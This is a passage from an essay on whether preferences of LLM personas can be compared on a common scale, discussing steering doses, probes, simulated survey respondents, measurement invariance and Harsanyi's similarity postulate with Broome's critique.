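The position of the persona's description also matters. When Gilg and colleagues moved the evil persona's description to an earlier message, the top of its range fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. In log-odds, the drop was from 2.8 to 2.2, about a fifth. The persona and the doses were the same, so either the response to a dose depends on the layout of the conversation, or the move changed how strongly the network played the persona. Either possibility would make it harder to use the dose as a unit.

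A more basic problem is that steering only one task affects the two personas differently. When both tasks were benign, a negative dose on one could make the Assistant reject it completely, but a positive dose barely raised its choice rate, which stopped near 50%. For the evil persona, the same positive treatment pushed the rate above 70%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the Assistant already values most benign tasks so highly that steering can't raise their value much further, whereas the evil persona dislikes them, which leaves more room for an increase.

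This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the dose isn't a fixed unit even for the Assistant. The definition requires a dose of *t* to add *t* to the utility of every outcome, but here it adds a lot in one direction and almost nothing in the other. Comparing the two personas on benign tasks would then show each one's position on its scale rather than the size of its unit. Pairs of harmful tasks look more promising, because the personas' curves for steering one task converged there.

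### Why one strong dose isn't enough

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of dose mathematically in a simplified model. The probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases, but the context changes where a given dose falls on the curve. In tests on eleven real models, the curves were mostly S-shaped too. The paper also proves that at very large doses a network's output stops depending on the prompt. Since the prompt contains the persona's description, every persona must give the same answers once the dose is large enough. Close agreement between personas at a strong dose may therefore only show that the vector has overridden their descriptions.

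The same vector can also need different doses in different settings. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in ordinary chat and while they worked as agents with tools. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached half of the full effect at 62 per cent of the dose it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more than in chat. Comparing the two settings at a single dose was misleading. For one model, the effect in the agent setting was 3.9 times as large as in chat at one dose and 0.6 times as large at another. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering looked stronger for agents at some doses and weaker at others. Pinto didn't compare personas, but a persona's description also changes the context, so comparing Sanders and Trump at one dose could be misleading in the same way.

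Steering barely works on some models. Gilg and colleagues could predict the Assistant's choices on Qwen-3.5-122B even better than on Gemma, but steering moved them by at most 6 percentage points in a small trial with ten pairs of tasks. Doses up to 40 times as large moved them by no more than 17 points. A signal can predict choices even if an experimenter can't use it to change them, and a dose can't serve as a unit for a network whose choices it barely affects.

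Gemma responds to the vector, but the Assistant's choices don't seem to depend on it. Blocking the vector changed almost none of them, while blocking a random direction changed between 4 and 25 per cent.

This result is less damaging to the proposal than it sounds. The dose of the vector needed to offset a preference could still measure that preference's strength, even if the preference comes from elsewhere in the network, provided the two combine in the same way for every persona. Gilg and colleagues also counted only whether the persona's most common choice changed. A preference that fell from a log-odds of 4 to 2 would have counted as unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much of a preference's strength the vector carries.

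### Reading the signal instead of changing it

An experimenter could read the strength of a preference from the probe without changing the activations. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics, gave the network a reply that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones for the Assistant and 1.15 points higher for the evil persona.

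The change of sign fits what the two characters want, but the sizes are harder to interpret. The evil persona may prefer harm only a quarter as strongly as the Assistant prefers to avoid it, or its preference may be just as strong and the network may represent it on a scale a quarter of the size.

A third explanation is that the score includes a fixed component that favors benign tasks, since probes partly reflect the preferences of the persona they were trained on. If this component contributes −1.7 to the gap under either persona, the remaining gap is about −2.8 for the Assistant and +2.8 for the evil persona, so their preferences look equally strong. One reason to expect a fixed component is that a similar probe, trained on the output of a separate program that only encodes text, scored harmful tasks lower under both personas.

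The results for Aura, an AI character, suggest that a persona description can by itself shrink the gap between harmful and benign tasks. Aura ranks harmful tasks among its least favourite, much as the Assistant does, yet its gap was smaller. Aura might mind harm less, but any long description might also reduce the probe's scores, in which case part of the evil persona's small gap has nothing to do with how much it enjoys harm. The reversal isn't robust either, because it appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the reply. When they read it after the request, or used Qwen, the evil persona's gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

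The correlations between probe scores and utilities can't show which explanation is right, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A common unit depends on the slope, which is how many points the score rises when utility rises by one. If a persona's utilities for three tasks are 1, 2 and 3, scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a slope of 1 and scores of 10, 20 and 30 have a slope of 10, even though both sets correlate perfectly with the utilities.

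Calculating this slope for each persona wouldn't be enough, for two reasons. The slope depends partly on how accurate the probe is:

slope = correlation × (spread of scores / spread of utilities)

The Assistant's probe correlates at about 0.83 with the Assistant's utilities and at 0.243 with the evil persona's. If the spreads were equal, the evil persona's slope would be less than a third of the Assistant's, just because the probe predicts the evil persona's preferences less well. The utilities also have no common unit. Doubling all of the evil persona's utilities would halve its slope without changing anything in the network. To learn about the unit, an experimenter would have to compare slopes against something other than fitted utilities, and the dose is the obvious candidate.

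### A test that compares slopes

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* comes closest to such a test. In that study, a model chose between zones to which the researchers had attached good or bad feelings. They built their vector from short passages about states such as contentment, relief, distress and dread, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choices. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the network, which avoids having to count rare choices, and measured how much the log-odds rose with the dose.

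In three models, the researchers compared steering during the model's own visits to a zone with steering during visits by a person called Maya. The effect of Maya's visits on the model's choice was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times the effect of its own. But the model was the only chooser, and a common unit for personas needs equal slopes for different choosers. The researchers came nearer to testing this when they asked the model to predict what Maya and a third person, Sam, would choose. Steering moved its predictions about Sam at least as much as its own choices, although Sam had never been to either zone. This suggests that the network treats the feeling as a fact about the zone that applies to everyone. That would make slopes equal across choosers, but it would be poor evidence that the slopes measure what each chooser wants.

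*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* also shows that the slope can easily change. In two models, it became much steeper when the question asked which zone to avoid instead of which to continue in. A common unit requires doses from separate visits to add up, but a single strong exposure tended to have more effect than several weak ones with the same total dose. The slope also grew during training. In OLMo-2-32B, the vector had little effect on choices before post-training and a much larger effect after a stage that trains the model to favour preferred answers, though the vector's direction barely changed. Personas made by further training could therefore share a signal and still respond to it differently. Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues steered successfully, showed no robust effect in this study.

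A proper dose test would use the same pairs of options for every persona and read the log-odds from the network at several small doses, with each pair shown in both orders. It would fit a separate slope for each pair to avoid the distortion from pooling. It would use only the range where the log-odds rise in a straight line, which excludes options near the top of a persona's scale.

The results could be evidence against using the dose as a unit. If one persona's slope varied widely between pairs, or if moving its description changed the slope by a fifth, as may have happened with the evil persona, the conversion rates would be only rough. A vector built from emotional passages should also give about the same rates as one trained on choices. If the first implied that one of Sanders's units of log-odds was worth two of Trump's, and the second implied the reverse, the designer of the assembly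 would face the same problem as Adam and Eve with dollars and hours of quiet. If the rates did agree, they would be worth checking against shared desires such as food and sleep.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't reveal differences that arise before the point in the network where the dose is added. Dividing by the slope removes only differences in how the network turns value into answers. If the network represents everything one persona wants with activations twice as large, that persona's preferences will all equal twice as many doses. The preferences may really be twice as strong, or the network may just use a larger scale for that persona. Converting preferences into doses assumes that they really are twice as strong.

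## Do simulated people carry over the scales of the people they imitate?

If a network uses a different scale for each persona, it may be imitating people well, because people also express themselves on different scales. Suppose Adam calls a good bowl of soup "life-changing" and Eve calls hers "fine". To predict what each would write, a network has to learn how strongly they tend to express themselves as well as what they like.

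Personas' intensities are difficult to use as evidence about real people, whether or not the personas are faithful imitations. A persona that faithfully imitates a kind of person also imitates how strongly such people express themselves, so comparing the simulated Adam with the simulated Eve is as hard as comparing the real ones. If the imitation isn't faithful, the personas may all use one scale, but it comes from the model and so reveals little about how much the people they represent care.

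As a rough picture, suppose that

reported intensity = manner × strength

where strength is how much a person really cares. If Adam has a strength of 2 and a manner of 4, he reports 8. If Eve has a strength of 4 and a manner of 1, she reports 4. Faithful personas would report 8 and 4 too, which makes Adam's preference look twice as strong as Eve's when it is really half as strong. An unfaithful network might report 5 for both, because it has replaced them with a typical person.

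A useful middle possibility is that the network keeps each person's strength but gives everyone the same manner. The personas might then report 2 and 4, or 6 and 12. This is hard to learn from what people write about themselves, which records only the product of manner and strength. But people also write about each other. A daughter may warn a doctor that her father never complains, so if he mentions pain, it is serious. From many such passages, a network could learn to distinguish how strong a preference is from how strongly it is expressed.

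### Simulated voters follow the party line

Surveys are a good test of how faithful personas are, because researchers can compare the simulated answers with real ones. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys and had the models answer as those people. In one survey, 622 people had answered 14 questions on five subjects, and most had answered them again ten days later.

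The simulated people were too predictable. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. Neither result depends on the size of the unit. Two other results do: the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as among real people, and the spread of answers within each party was only 41 to 91 per cent as large. Intensities from such personas would mostly reflect how the network represents a typical Democrat or Republican.

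The personas also overreacted to persuasion. When real people read a news-style message about an issue, their opinions moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The opinions of personas on Qwen3.8-27B moved by 0.64, and those of personas on Gemma-4-26B by 0.45. Judging from the simulation, people's opinions would seem far less firmly held than they are.

Researchers often try to make simulated people more varied by raising the sampling temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding life stories. Bang and colleagues found that these methods reduce the correlations mainly by making the answers more random. On Qwen, the personas' retest reliability, which measures how well a person's answers predict their answers on another occasion, was 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. Simulated people switched sides on an issue in 15 to 18 per cent of cases, compared with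 8 per cent for real people over ten days. When preference strength is measured in log-odds, inconsistent answers count as weak preferences, so this extra randomness would make everyone seem to care less.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona lasting traits of its own: how closely it follows politics, how much it values things like tradition and security, and on which issues it departs from its party. They then made likely answers likelier. At equal reliability, this method reproduced the human correlations better than any alternative in all six combinations of model and survey, although its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

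Sharpening works like lowering the sampling temperature. The setting that Bang and colleagues chose multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 6.7 for every persona, but the personas became more consistent on Gemma, where they switched sides in only 0.4 per cent of cases, than on Qwen, where they switched in 7.4 per cent.

Finally, they adjusted the answers separately for each group to match the totals that survey organisations publish for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The same raw answer could therefore become a 4 for a simulated Democrat and a 5 for a simulated Republican. This makes the simulated public more like the real one. But if real Republicans tend to use more extreme numbers than Democrats who care equally, the adjustment copies that habit into the personas and gives each party its own scale.

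### Ratings that stay near the middle

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, using profiles with facts such as age, education, sector and whether the person was a manager.

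The models avoided the ends of the rating scales and overused the middle. Across the questions, a simulated person's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person. A simple classifier could tell the simulated respondents from the real ones almost perfectly.

The results suggest that the models didn't shrink everyone's answers by the same factor. In the typical model, answers to the same question varied about half as much between simulated people as between real ones. Yet changing a profile from non-manager to manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Doubling every answer's distance from the average would roughly restore the human spread, but it would also make the gap between managers and other employees about twice as large as it should be.

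The models accurately reproduce the difference in managers' answers, but this doesn't solve the problem of comparison. Real managers may be more engaged in their work, or they may describe themselves more favourably, and we can't tell from the personas' answers which explanation is right.

Profiles like these also contain very little information about individuals. In a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing an answer. All 14 were worse at predicting a particular employee's answer than a baseline that used only how often other employees had given each answer. Even a regression fitted to real people's profiles and answers improved on that baseline by only 1.0 per cent. A persona built from a few demographic facts, like those in the citizen assembly,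 can therefore carry over the scale of a group at best, and not the scale of one electrician who exaggerates.

Some of the narrowness comes from how researchers ask for ratings. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, simulated 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy personal care products. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a number from 1 to 5, the models usually gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most of the real people had given 4 or 5.

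The researchers then let each persona reply in its own words, and a separate program compared the reply with a reference statement for each point on the scale. On a measure where 1 means that the simulated and real ratings are spread identically, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88. The persona and the network were the same both times, so the narrow scale was not a fixed property of either. In the first Lithuanian audit, translating the questionnaire into English also changed the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the survey did.

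A realistic spread is still weak evidence that the ratings measure what people want. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt, its spread of ratings came even closer to the human one, with a score of 0.91. But the ratings became a much worse guide to which products people preferred. The correlation between the model's average ratings and the real ones fell from 92 to 50 per cent of the maximum the data allowed.

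The demographic details also carried over an ambiguity in human ratings. Personas with money problems gave lower ratings, just as real people with money problems did. But someone who can't afford a face cream may want it as much as someone who can easily afford it. A model that correctly imitates both people's ratings will then make the poorer person's desire look weaker than it is.

### Testing whether a questionnaire works alike in two groups

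Psychologists have a standard test for whether two groups use a questionnaire in the same way, called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes judging AI systems by human tests, treats it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The test assumes that several questions measure one hidden trait, such as how much people care about parks:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

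The loading is how many points an answer rises when the trait rises by one. The intercept is the answer someone gives when the trait is zero. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Metric invariance matters for a common unit because the loadings determine how far apart two people's answers are when their traits differ by one. Unequal intercepts would only move the zero, which doesn't affect a sum of differences.

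However, metric invariance does not establish a common unit. Suppose three questions about parks have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 among women, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 among men. Nobody can observe the trait itself, and halving every loading has the same effect on the answers as halving the trait's spread, so statisticians have to set the unit by convention, for example by fixing the first loading at 1 in both groups. The men's loadings then become 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and their feelings about parks appear to vary half as much as the women's. But the men's feelings may vary just as much, with the men using half as much of the response scale to express them.

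The test can detect a difference only when the ratio between the two groups' loadings varies from question to question. If the men's loadings were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, no single conversion rate could turn men's answers into women's for all three questions. A failed test therefore rules out a single rate. If the groups pass, one rate would work for every question, but the test doesn't determine that rate.

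Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues applied the test to simulated people in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025). In each of four studies, they asked GPT-4o-mini to impersonate about 300 British people of given ages and genders, and compared the answers with those of a similar number of real people. Metric invariance failed for a questionnaire about noticing climate change, partly held for one about computer skills, and held for two new questionnaires. The spread of the scores still differed markedly between real and simulated people, a kind of difference the test can't interpret.

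They also compared simulated men with simulated women, which is a closer test of the shared-model argument. The loadings were equal or nearly equal, although the intercepts differed in the climate questionnaire. This is some evidence that one conversion rate would work between these personas.

This test was easy to pass, though. In the first Lithuanian audit, changing a persona's gender moved its answers by only 0.06 standard deviations, so simulated men and women may have equal loadings because the model hardly distinguishes them. The model also answered each questionnaire in a single reply. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model that answers 4 early on may keep reusing it for similar questions, though they haven't tested this. This would give all personas similar loadings regardless of what they cared about. A more informative test would compare Democrats with Republicans, or effusive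 personas with reserved ones, and ask each question in a new conversation.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects these tests for simulated people as "both trivial and irrelevant", because even human groups often fail them. This is a fair objection to using invariance to score how well a model imitates people, but it doesn't help someone who wants to add up intensities. If two human groups fail the test, there is no simple way to convert one group's answers to the other's scale, and a faithful simulation of those groups would have the same problem.

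### Telling strength from manner

The middle position requires a measure that tracks how much a persona cares, regardless of how it talks. An experimenter could test for this with four personas, two effusive and two reserved. In each pair, one has attended every council meeting about the park for ten years and the other has never attended any. A good measure should give the two attendees about the same score, and score both above the other two. If the effusive persona who never attends scores higher than the reserved attendee, the measure is tracking how the personas talk. The experimenter could run this test on ratings, log-odds and doses of steering.

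Survey researchers use a related technique with real people, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same short story as well as their own situation, and the researchers use the story ratings to correct for how each person uses the scale. If Adam rates a neighbour's loss of a local park as a 9 and Eve rates it as a 3, Adam's other ratings might count for a third as much as Eve's. The story, like hunger and food, works as a shared anchor only if it matters equally to both, and a persona who loves parks might sincerely think the loss is worse.

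Passing such tests would show that the network separates how strongly people care from how they express it, in roughly the way people do when they judge each other. That separation could still be wrong. For example, someone who campaigns for a park may care more about it than others do, or may just have more free evenings.

The middle position also requires real people's preferences to be comparable. If Jevons was right that nobody can discover how one person's feelings compare with another's, the network could not have learned the answer from any text. If he was wrong, and people's behaviour does reveal how much they care, the network may have learned good estimates from millions of descriptions of behaviour. But the comparison would then rest on the evidence about people that the network has summarised. A different network trained on the same text could make the same comparison just as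 well, so it would matter little that one network plays both Adam and Eve.

### Whose preferences are they?

A more limited claim is that the personas' own preferences are comparable, even if they can't be used to learn about real people. This claim seems strongest if a single subject, most obviously the network, has all of those preferences, as one person has preferences about both soup and parks.

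Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what the network is. At one extreme, it has alien goals of its own and only acts out its characters. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth. The argument needs a single subject who has both Adam's and Eve's preferences, and neither extreme provides one. On the operating-system view, Adam and Eve each have their own preferences, and no further subject has both. On the alien-goals view, there is a further subject, but its preferences differ from the ones Adam and Eve express.

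A more ordinary possibility is that the Assistant's preferences affect what other characters say. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the Assistant likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it also gave the outcome the Assistant prefers a higher probability, whereas before post-training it gave each outcome a probability of about half. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in all of the model's text, perhaps for every persona.

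Leakage would give the personas a shared bias, but not a shared unit. In the earlier example of six citizens, four favour A with an intensity of 1 and two favour B with 5, so B wins by ten to four. If the Assistant favours A and leakage shifts every citizen by 1.5 towards A, the four favour A with 2.5 each and the two favour B with 3.5 each. A then wins by ten to seven, although no citizen's real counterpart has changed their mind. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of the Assistant's preferences beneath Gemma's other personas, so leakage may depend on the model or on how extreme the options are.

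*Where is the Mind?*, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, asks which parts of a language model's activity would belong to the same mind, if it has any. They think three answers are serious candidates, and each has different consequences for Adam and Eve:

| A mind is | Adam and Eve in separate conversations | Adam and Eve in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model running in one conversation | Two minds | One mind |
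| The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Two minds | Two minds |
| The mechanisms behind one persona, wherever it appears | Two minds | Two minds |

Experimenters usually start a new conversation for each persona, so the personas are two separate minds on all three views. They could put both personas in one conversation, but the personas might then affect each other. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked before the edit, and a language model all ten times they asked after it. If earlier activations influence a character that much, Adam's replies could easily affect Eve's. Sharing one mind also wouldn't guarantee that the personas shared one scale, since a monkey's neurons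 change their scale from session to session.

The table assumes that Adam and Eve are personas in Beckmann and Butlin's strict sense, not shallow roles. For example, when the Assistant plays Voldemort as a shallow role, it still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. An electrician described in a few lines is probably a shallow role too. If so, the third view would treat Adam and Eve as one mind, because the Assistant is playing both. But their intensities would then be the Assistant's portrayal of how much two people care, much as an actor decides how loudly each character shouts.

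## How does the argument compare with Harsanyi's similarity postulate?

John Harsanyi, like the designer of the citizen assembly, wanted to compare people's preferences so that he could average them. He argued that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average utility if they had an equal chance of ending up as any of its members, and that moral judgements are choices of this kind. Averaging requires a common unit, and his defence of one has the same structure as the shared-model argument. He claimed that one function produces everybody's utilities, then added an assumption about how strongly different people react. Philosophers have found several faults in his version, and we can check for most of them by examining the network.

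### One formula for everybody

Harsanyi wrote the function as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

Here A_i is person i's position, including income, possessions, health, work and family. R_i is a list of the psychological characteristics that make i's utilities different from other people's, summing up the effects of genes, education and experience. V stands for the psychological laws that determine how much utility someone with those characteristics gets from that position.

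V is the same for everyone because Harsanyi put every difference between people into R. If Adam enjoys clam chowder more than Eve does, something about them must explain it, and R includes whatever that is. V is therefore shared partly because of how R is defined. This guarantees a single function but not a common unit, since anyone can rescale V separately for each R, just as they can rescale a network's valuation for each persona.

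Harsanyi's similarity postulate supplies the unit for comparing people's utilities. It says that people react alike once we allow for differences in things like taste and health. Suppose two people eat the same good dinner, and we have allowed for their tastes, their health and how much food their bodies need. Harsanyi thought we should then assume that they get about the same satisfaction from it.

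Harsanyi admitted that nobody can test the postulate, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes his appeal to simplicity as a pragmatic defence. Harsanyi also appealed to consistency. People already rely on the postulate when they assume that their neighbours have feelings. He thought it illogical to accept that a neighbour enjoys dinner but refuse to form any view about how much they enjoy it.

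### Two ways to estimate V

Using V to compare Adam with Eve requires some idea of its values. In principle, a psychologist could discover the laws behind V, measure each person's position and characteristics, and calculate the answer. But Harsanyi thought we know very little about these laws, so anyone who uses the formula must rely on a personal and very imperfect estimate of V.

People usually make that estimate by imagining themselves in Adam's place, with his tastes, education and background, and asking how much satisfaction the chowder would give them. *The Homeless Observer* (2010), a history of Harsanyi's early work, describes how he moved between 1950 and 1964 from this sort of empathetic understanding towards the more detached approach of game theory. But in 1977 he still treated imaginative empathy as the basis of comparison.

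People can make mistakes when they imagine someone else's experience. Someone who hates seafood, for example, may judge a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. Harsanyi expected more errors when the two people come from very different cultures, and he thought some cases might be hopeless. Suppose a group of people claim to love an obscure kind of abstract art, and an outsider can't see the appeal despite trying hard. The outsider may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi replied that few important decisions depend on such cases, and that a comparison can be meaningful even if it is mistaken.

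### The network in the place of V

In the shared-model argument, the network takes the place of V and the persona's description takes the place of R:

| | Harsanyi's people | Prompted personas |
|---|---|---|
| Position (A) | Income, health, work, family and so on | The option in the question, plus any circumstances in the prompt |
| Characteristics (R) | Effects of genes, education and experience | The persona's description |
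| Common function (V) | Psychological laws that nobody knows well | The network's weights, which an experimenter can run |
| Output | Satisfaction | Activations and word probabilities |
| Reason to expect one unit | Shared humanity | Shared weights |

The match is only this close for personas that come from prompts, since further training would change V itself.

The network has advantages over Harsanyi's V. Harsanyi had to assume that V exists and guess at it, while an experimenter can run the network for any description and any option. He also couldn't list everything in a real person's R, which includes a childhood that nobody recorded in full. A persona's prompt, however, contains everything that distinguishes it from the other personas. An experimenter can also change one item and keep the rest, such as by giving a simulated Republican a different education.

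Harsanyi also had to assume that people with no observable differences have no hidden ones, but two runs of the same prompt certainly use the same scale.

But an experimenter can run V without understanding it. Harsanyi's V produces utilities, whereas a network produces probabilities for words, using a huge number of unlabeled activations. The experimenter knows every step of the arithmetic but not which step, if any, computes the strength of a preference. Researchers use probes to look for that step, but the probes that Gilg and colleagues trained transferred only partly from one persona to another.

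The shared network gives a weaker reason to expect a common unit than Harsanyi's appeal to what humans have in common. Harsanyi (1996), in *Utilities, preferences, and substantive goods*, argued that people's basic desires are much the same even though their preferences often differ greatly, and that good things benefit people ultimately by satisfying their biological and psychological needs and their personal interests. Two diners have stomachs that work in the same way, whereas a persona has no stomach and reports hunger because people in the training text do. If two personas' hunger is equally strong, that is because the network has learned this from what people wrote about their own hunger.

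The appeal to consistency doesn't carry over either. According to that appeal, people who already believe that their neighbours have feelings should accept comparisons as well. Nobody has established that personas feel anything, so a sceptic can consistently reject both the feelings and the comparisons. A defender could reply that the shared-model argument is about preferences, not feelings. But Harsanyi's postulate is about comparing amounts of satisfaction, and without satisfaction or something like it, it is unclear what would make two personas' preferences equally strong.

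Network training also weakens the case for assuming similarity. The postulate is reasonable when there is no sign of further differences between people, but a network may have learned to copy people's different scales of expression. Although R in Harsanyi's formula can include a passionate temperament, the formula doesn't help determine whether a passionate persona cares more or only uses stronger language.

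Harsanyi excluded irrational and antisocial preferences, as Gandjour notes, which would have avoided some of the hardest comparisons. A designer who did the same wouldn't need a conversion rate for Damien Kross's enjoyment of other people's suffering, but would still need one for his views about the park.

### A description can be a cause or an option

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that Harsanyi and several other economists misused the idea of a common function. Their mistake was to treat something that causes a preference as something that the person has a preference about. In one of Broome's examples, a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. If *c* is the amount of comfort in their life, *e* is the amount of excitement and *t* is their age, their utility is

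(*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

For a life with more comfort than excitement, this number rises with age. That doesn't mean the person likes getting older. Dividing the formula by *t*/100 gives

log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

At any age, the new formula ranks lives in the same order as the old one, but its value falls with age if *e* is greater than 1. Both formulas describe the same preferences and the same effect of age on them.

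The formulas also disagree about the strength of preferences, which matters more for a common unit. Compare a comfortable life (*c* = 100, *e* = 10) with an exciting one (*c* = 10, *e* = 100), using logarithms to base 10:

| | At 20, prefers the exciting life by | At 80, prefers the comfortable life by |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second formula | 3 | 0.75 |

If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old had to share one of these lives, the first formula would give a tie, and the second would clearly favour excitement. Their preferences don't show which formula is right. Age is part of R in this example, so a persona's description raises the same problem.

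According to Broome, this mistake undermines Harsanyi's argument about extended preferences. These are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, such as between being Adam with chowder and being Eve with tomato soup. Because V accounts for everything that causes anyone's preferences, Harsanyi concluded that everyone must have the same extended preferences, which could then be used to compare people.

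The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm stated the key step explicitly. If two people's preferences differ, something must make them differ, and Kolm proposed to "place this 'something' within the object of the preferences". Their preferences would then be identical. Broome calls this a fantasy. As an academic, Broome values knowledge, and still values it when imagining the life of a financial adviser who doesn't. V covers many different sets of preferences, one for each set of causes, and contains no information about how they compare.

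A description of a person in a prompt can be either a cause of preferences or an object of them. If the experimenter writes "You love clams" before a question about soup, the description is a cause, and the network computes what a clam lover would choose. If the question is whether it would be better to be a clam lover with chowder or a tomato lover with tomato soup, the descriptions are objects, because they are part of the options that some other persona is judging. In the shared-model argument, descriptions are only causes. So even if the network's valuation of the park is higher when it simulates Sanders than when it simulates Trump, it doesn't follow that anyone, including the network, would rather be Sanders with a park than Trump with one.

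A defender of the argument can avoid Broome's objection by saying that the network's valuation measures a quantity that each persona has, and doesn't express a preference between personas. Broome doesn't doubt that people can be compared, but thinks the comparisons must be based on something other than preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016) mention one possible basis in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Someone who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure can compare people by how similar their brain states are. For personas, the equivalent would be similar activations. This works only if the activations amount to something like pleasure, and that is the weakest part of the case for personas.

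### Asking the network to choose between lives

An experimenter could also put the descriptions into the options on purpose, and ask for extended preferences directly. Suppose a persona, the evaluator, is going to become either Adam or Eve, with all of that person's tastes, and must first choose one soup for whoever it becomes. If *p* is the chance of becoming Adam, chowder is the better choice when

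*p* × (Adam's gain from chowder) > (1 − *p*) × (Eve's loss from chowder)

Adam's gain is how much better chowder is for him than tomato soup, and Eve's loss is how much worse it is for her. If the evaluator is indifferent when *p* is a quarter, the evaluator treats Adam's preference as three times as strong as Eve's. Hammond (2013) uses a related idea in *Extending the Original Position*, arguing that both levels and units of utility become comparable if an observer can choose the probability of becoming each person.

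This method would give the designer a conversion rate, but the network has to answer as some persona, and the rate may depend on which one. Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, even on an academic's pay, and expects an adviser to prefer the adviser's life. A simulated academic and a simulated adviser might disagree about Adam and Eve in the same way.

Harsanyi also argued that such disagreements must be errors. If you took on every one of Adam's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would remain. Being Adam would therefore be exactly as good for you as it is for him, and the same is true for anyone else. So rational and well-informed evaluators should agree on how good it is.

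Broome accepts most of this reasoning but not its conclusion. Lives contain different kinds of good, such as knowledge and luxury, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better overall. Two evaluators can weigh these goods differently without either being irrational or misinformed. Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everyone's extended preferences coincide, at least on the usual undemanding view of what it takes to be rational and informed.

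The designer could ask many different evaluators and combine their answers, but this also has problems. Greaves and Lederman argue that any theory of well-being based on extended preferences has one of three unattractive consequences. The theory may rank a person's possible lives differently from how that person ranks them. For example, tomato soup might count as better for Adam although he prefers chowder. It may leave a huge number of comparisons between people undecided. Or it may imply a strange and circular-looking connection between what people prefer and what is good for them.

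If evaluators as different as a monk and a banker all became indifferent at about the same value of *p*, the designer would at least have a stable rate. But the agreement might still reflect a convention the network has learned about clam lovers and tomato lovers.

Some philosophers also question whether extended preferences make sense. Makena and Laurence are different people, so it is puzzling how she could prefer eating meat as herself to eating fish as him. Matthew Adler objects that an observer born in 1980 can't take the place of someone born in the first century BC, since being born at that time is essential to who that person is. Greaves and Lederman think such worries are less serious than they look. People have preferences about things they can't bring about, as when a sick person would prefer to be well, and it makes sense to say that John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus.

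A network can avoid Adler's problem if the experimenter uses the description as a cause, because the network has no date of birth to give up. But it may still fail to take on the outlook of the person described. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt describing Darwin had little effect on what the network represented as true, so a simulated Roman might consider a Roman's choices with modern beliefs about the world.

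Adler's own solution replaces empathy with sympathy. As Gandjour explains, Adler's observer ranks the outcomes out of concern for Adam and Eve, without imagining becoming either of them. An experimenter could likewise ask the Assistant which soup would be better for the two of them. The answer might be sensible, but the Assistant would be giving its opinion about two people, so it would no longer matter whether one network could also play them both.

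### Comparing people by simulating them

Goldman (1995), in *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, defended using imagination to compare people's utilities. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, Goldman claimed that ordinary people make these comparisons by simulating one another, and that this method is reliable.

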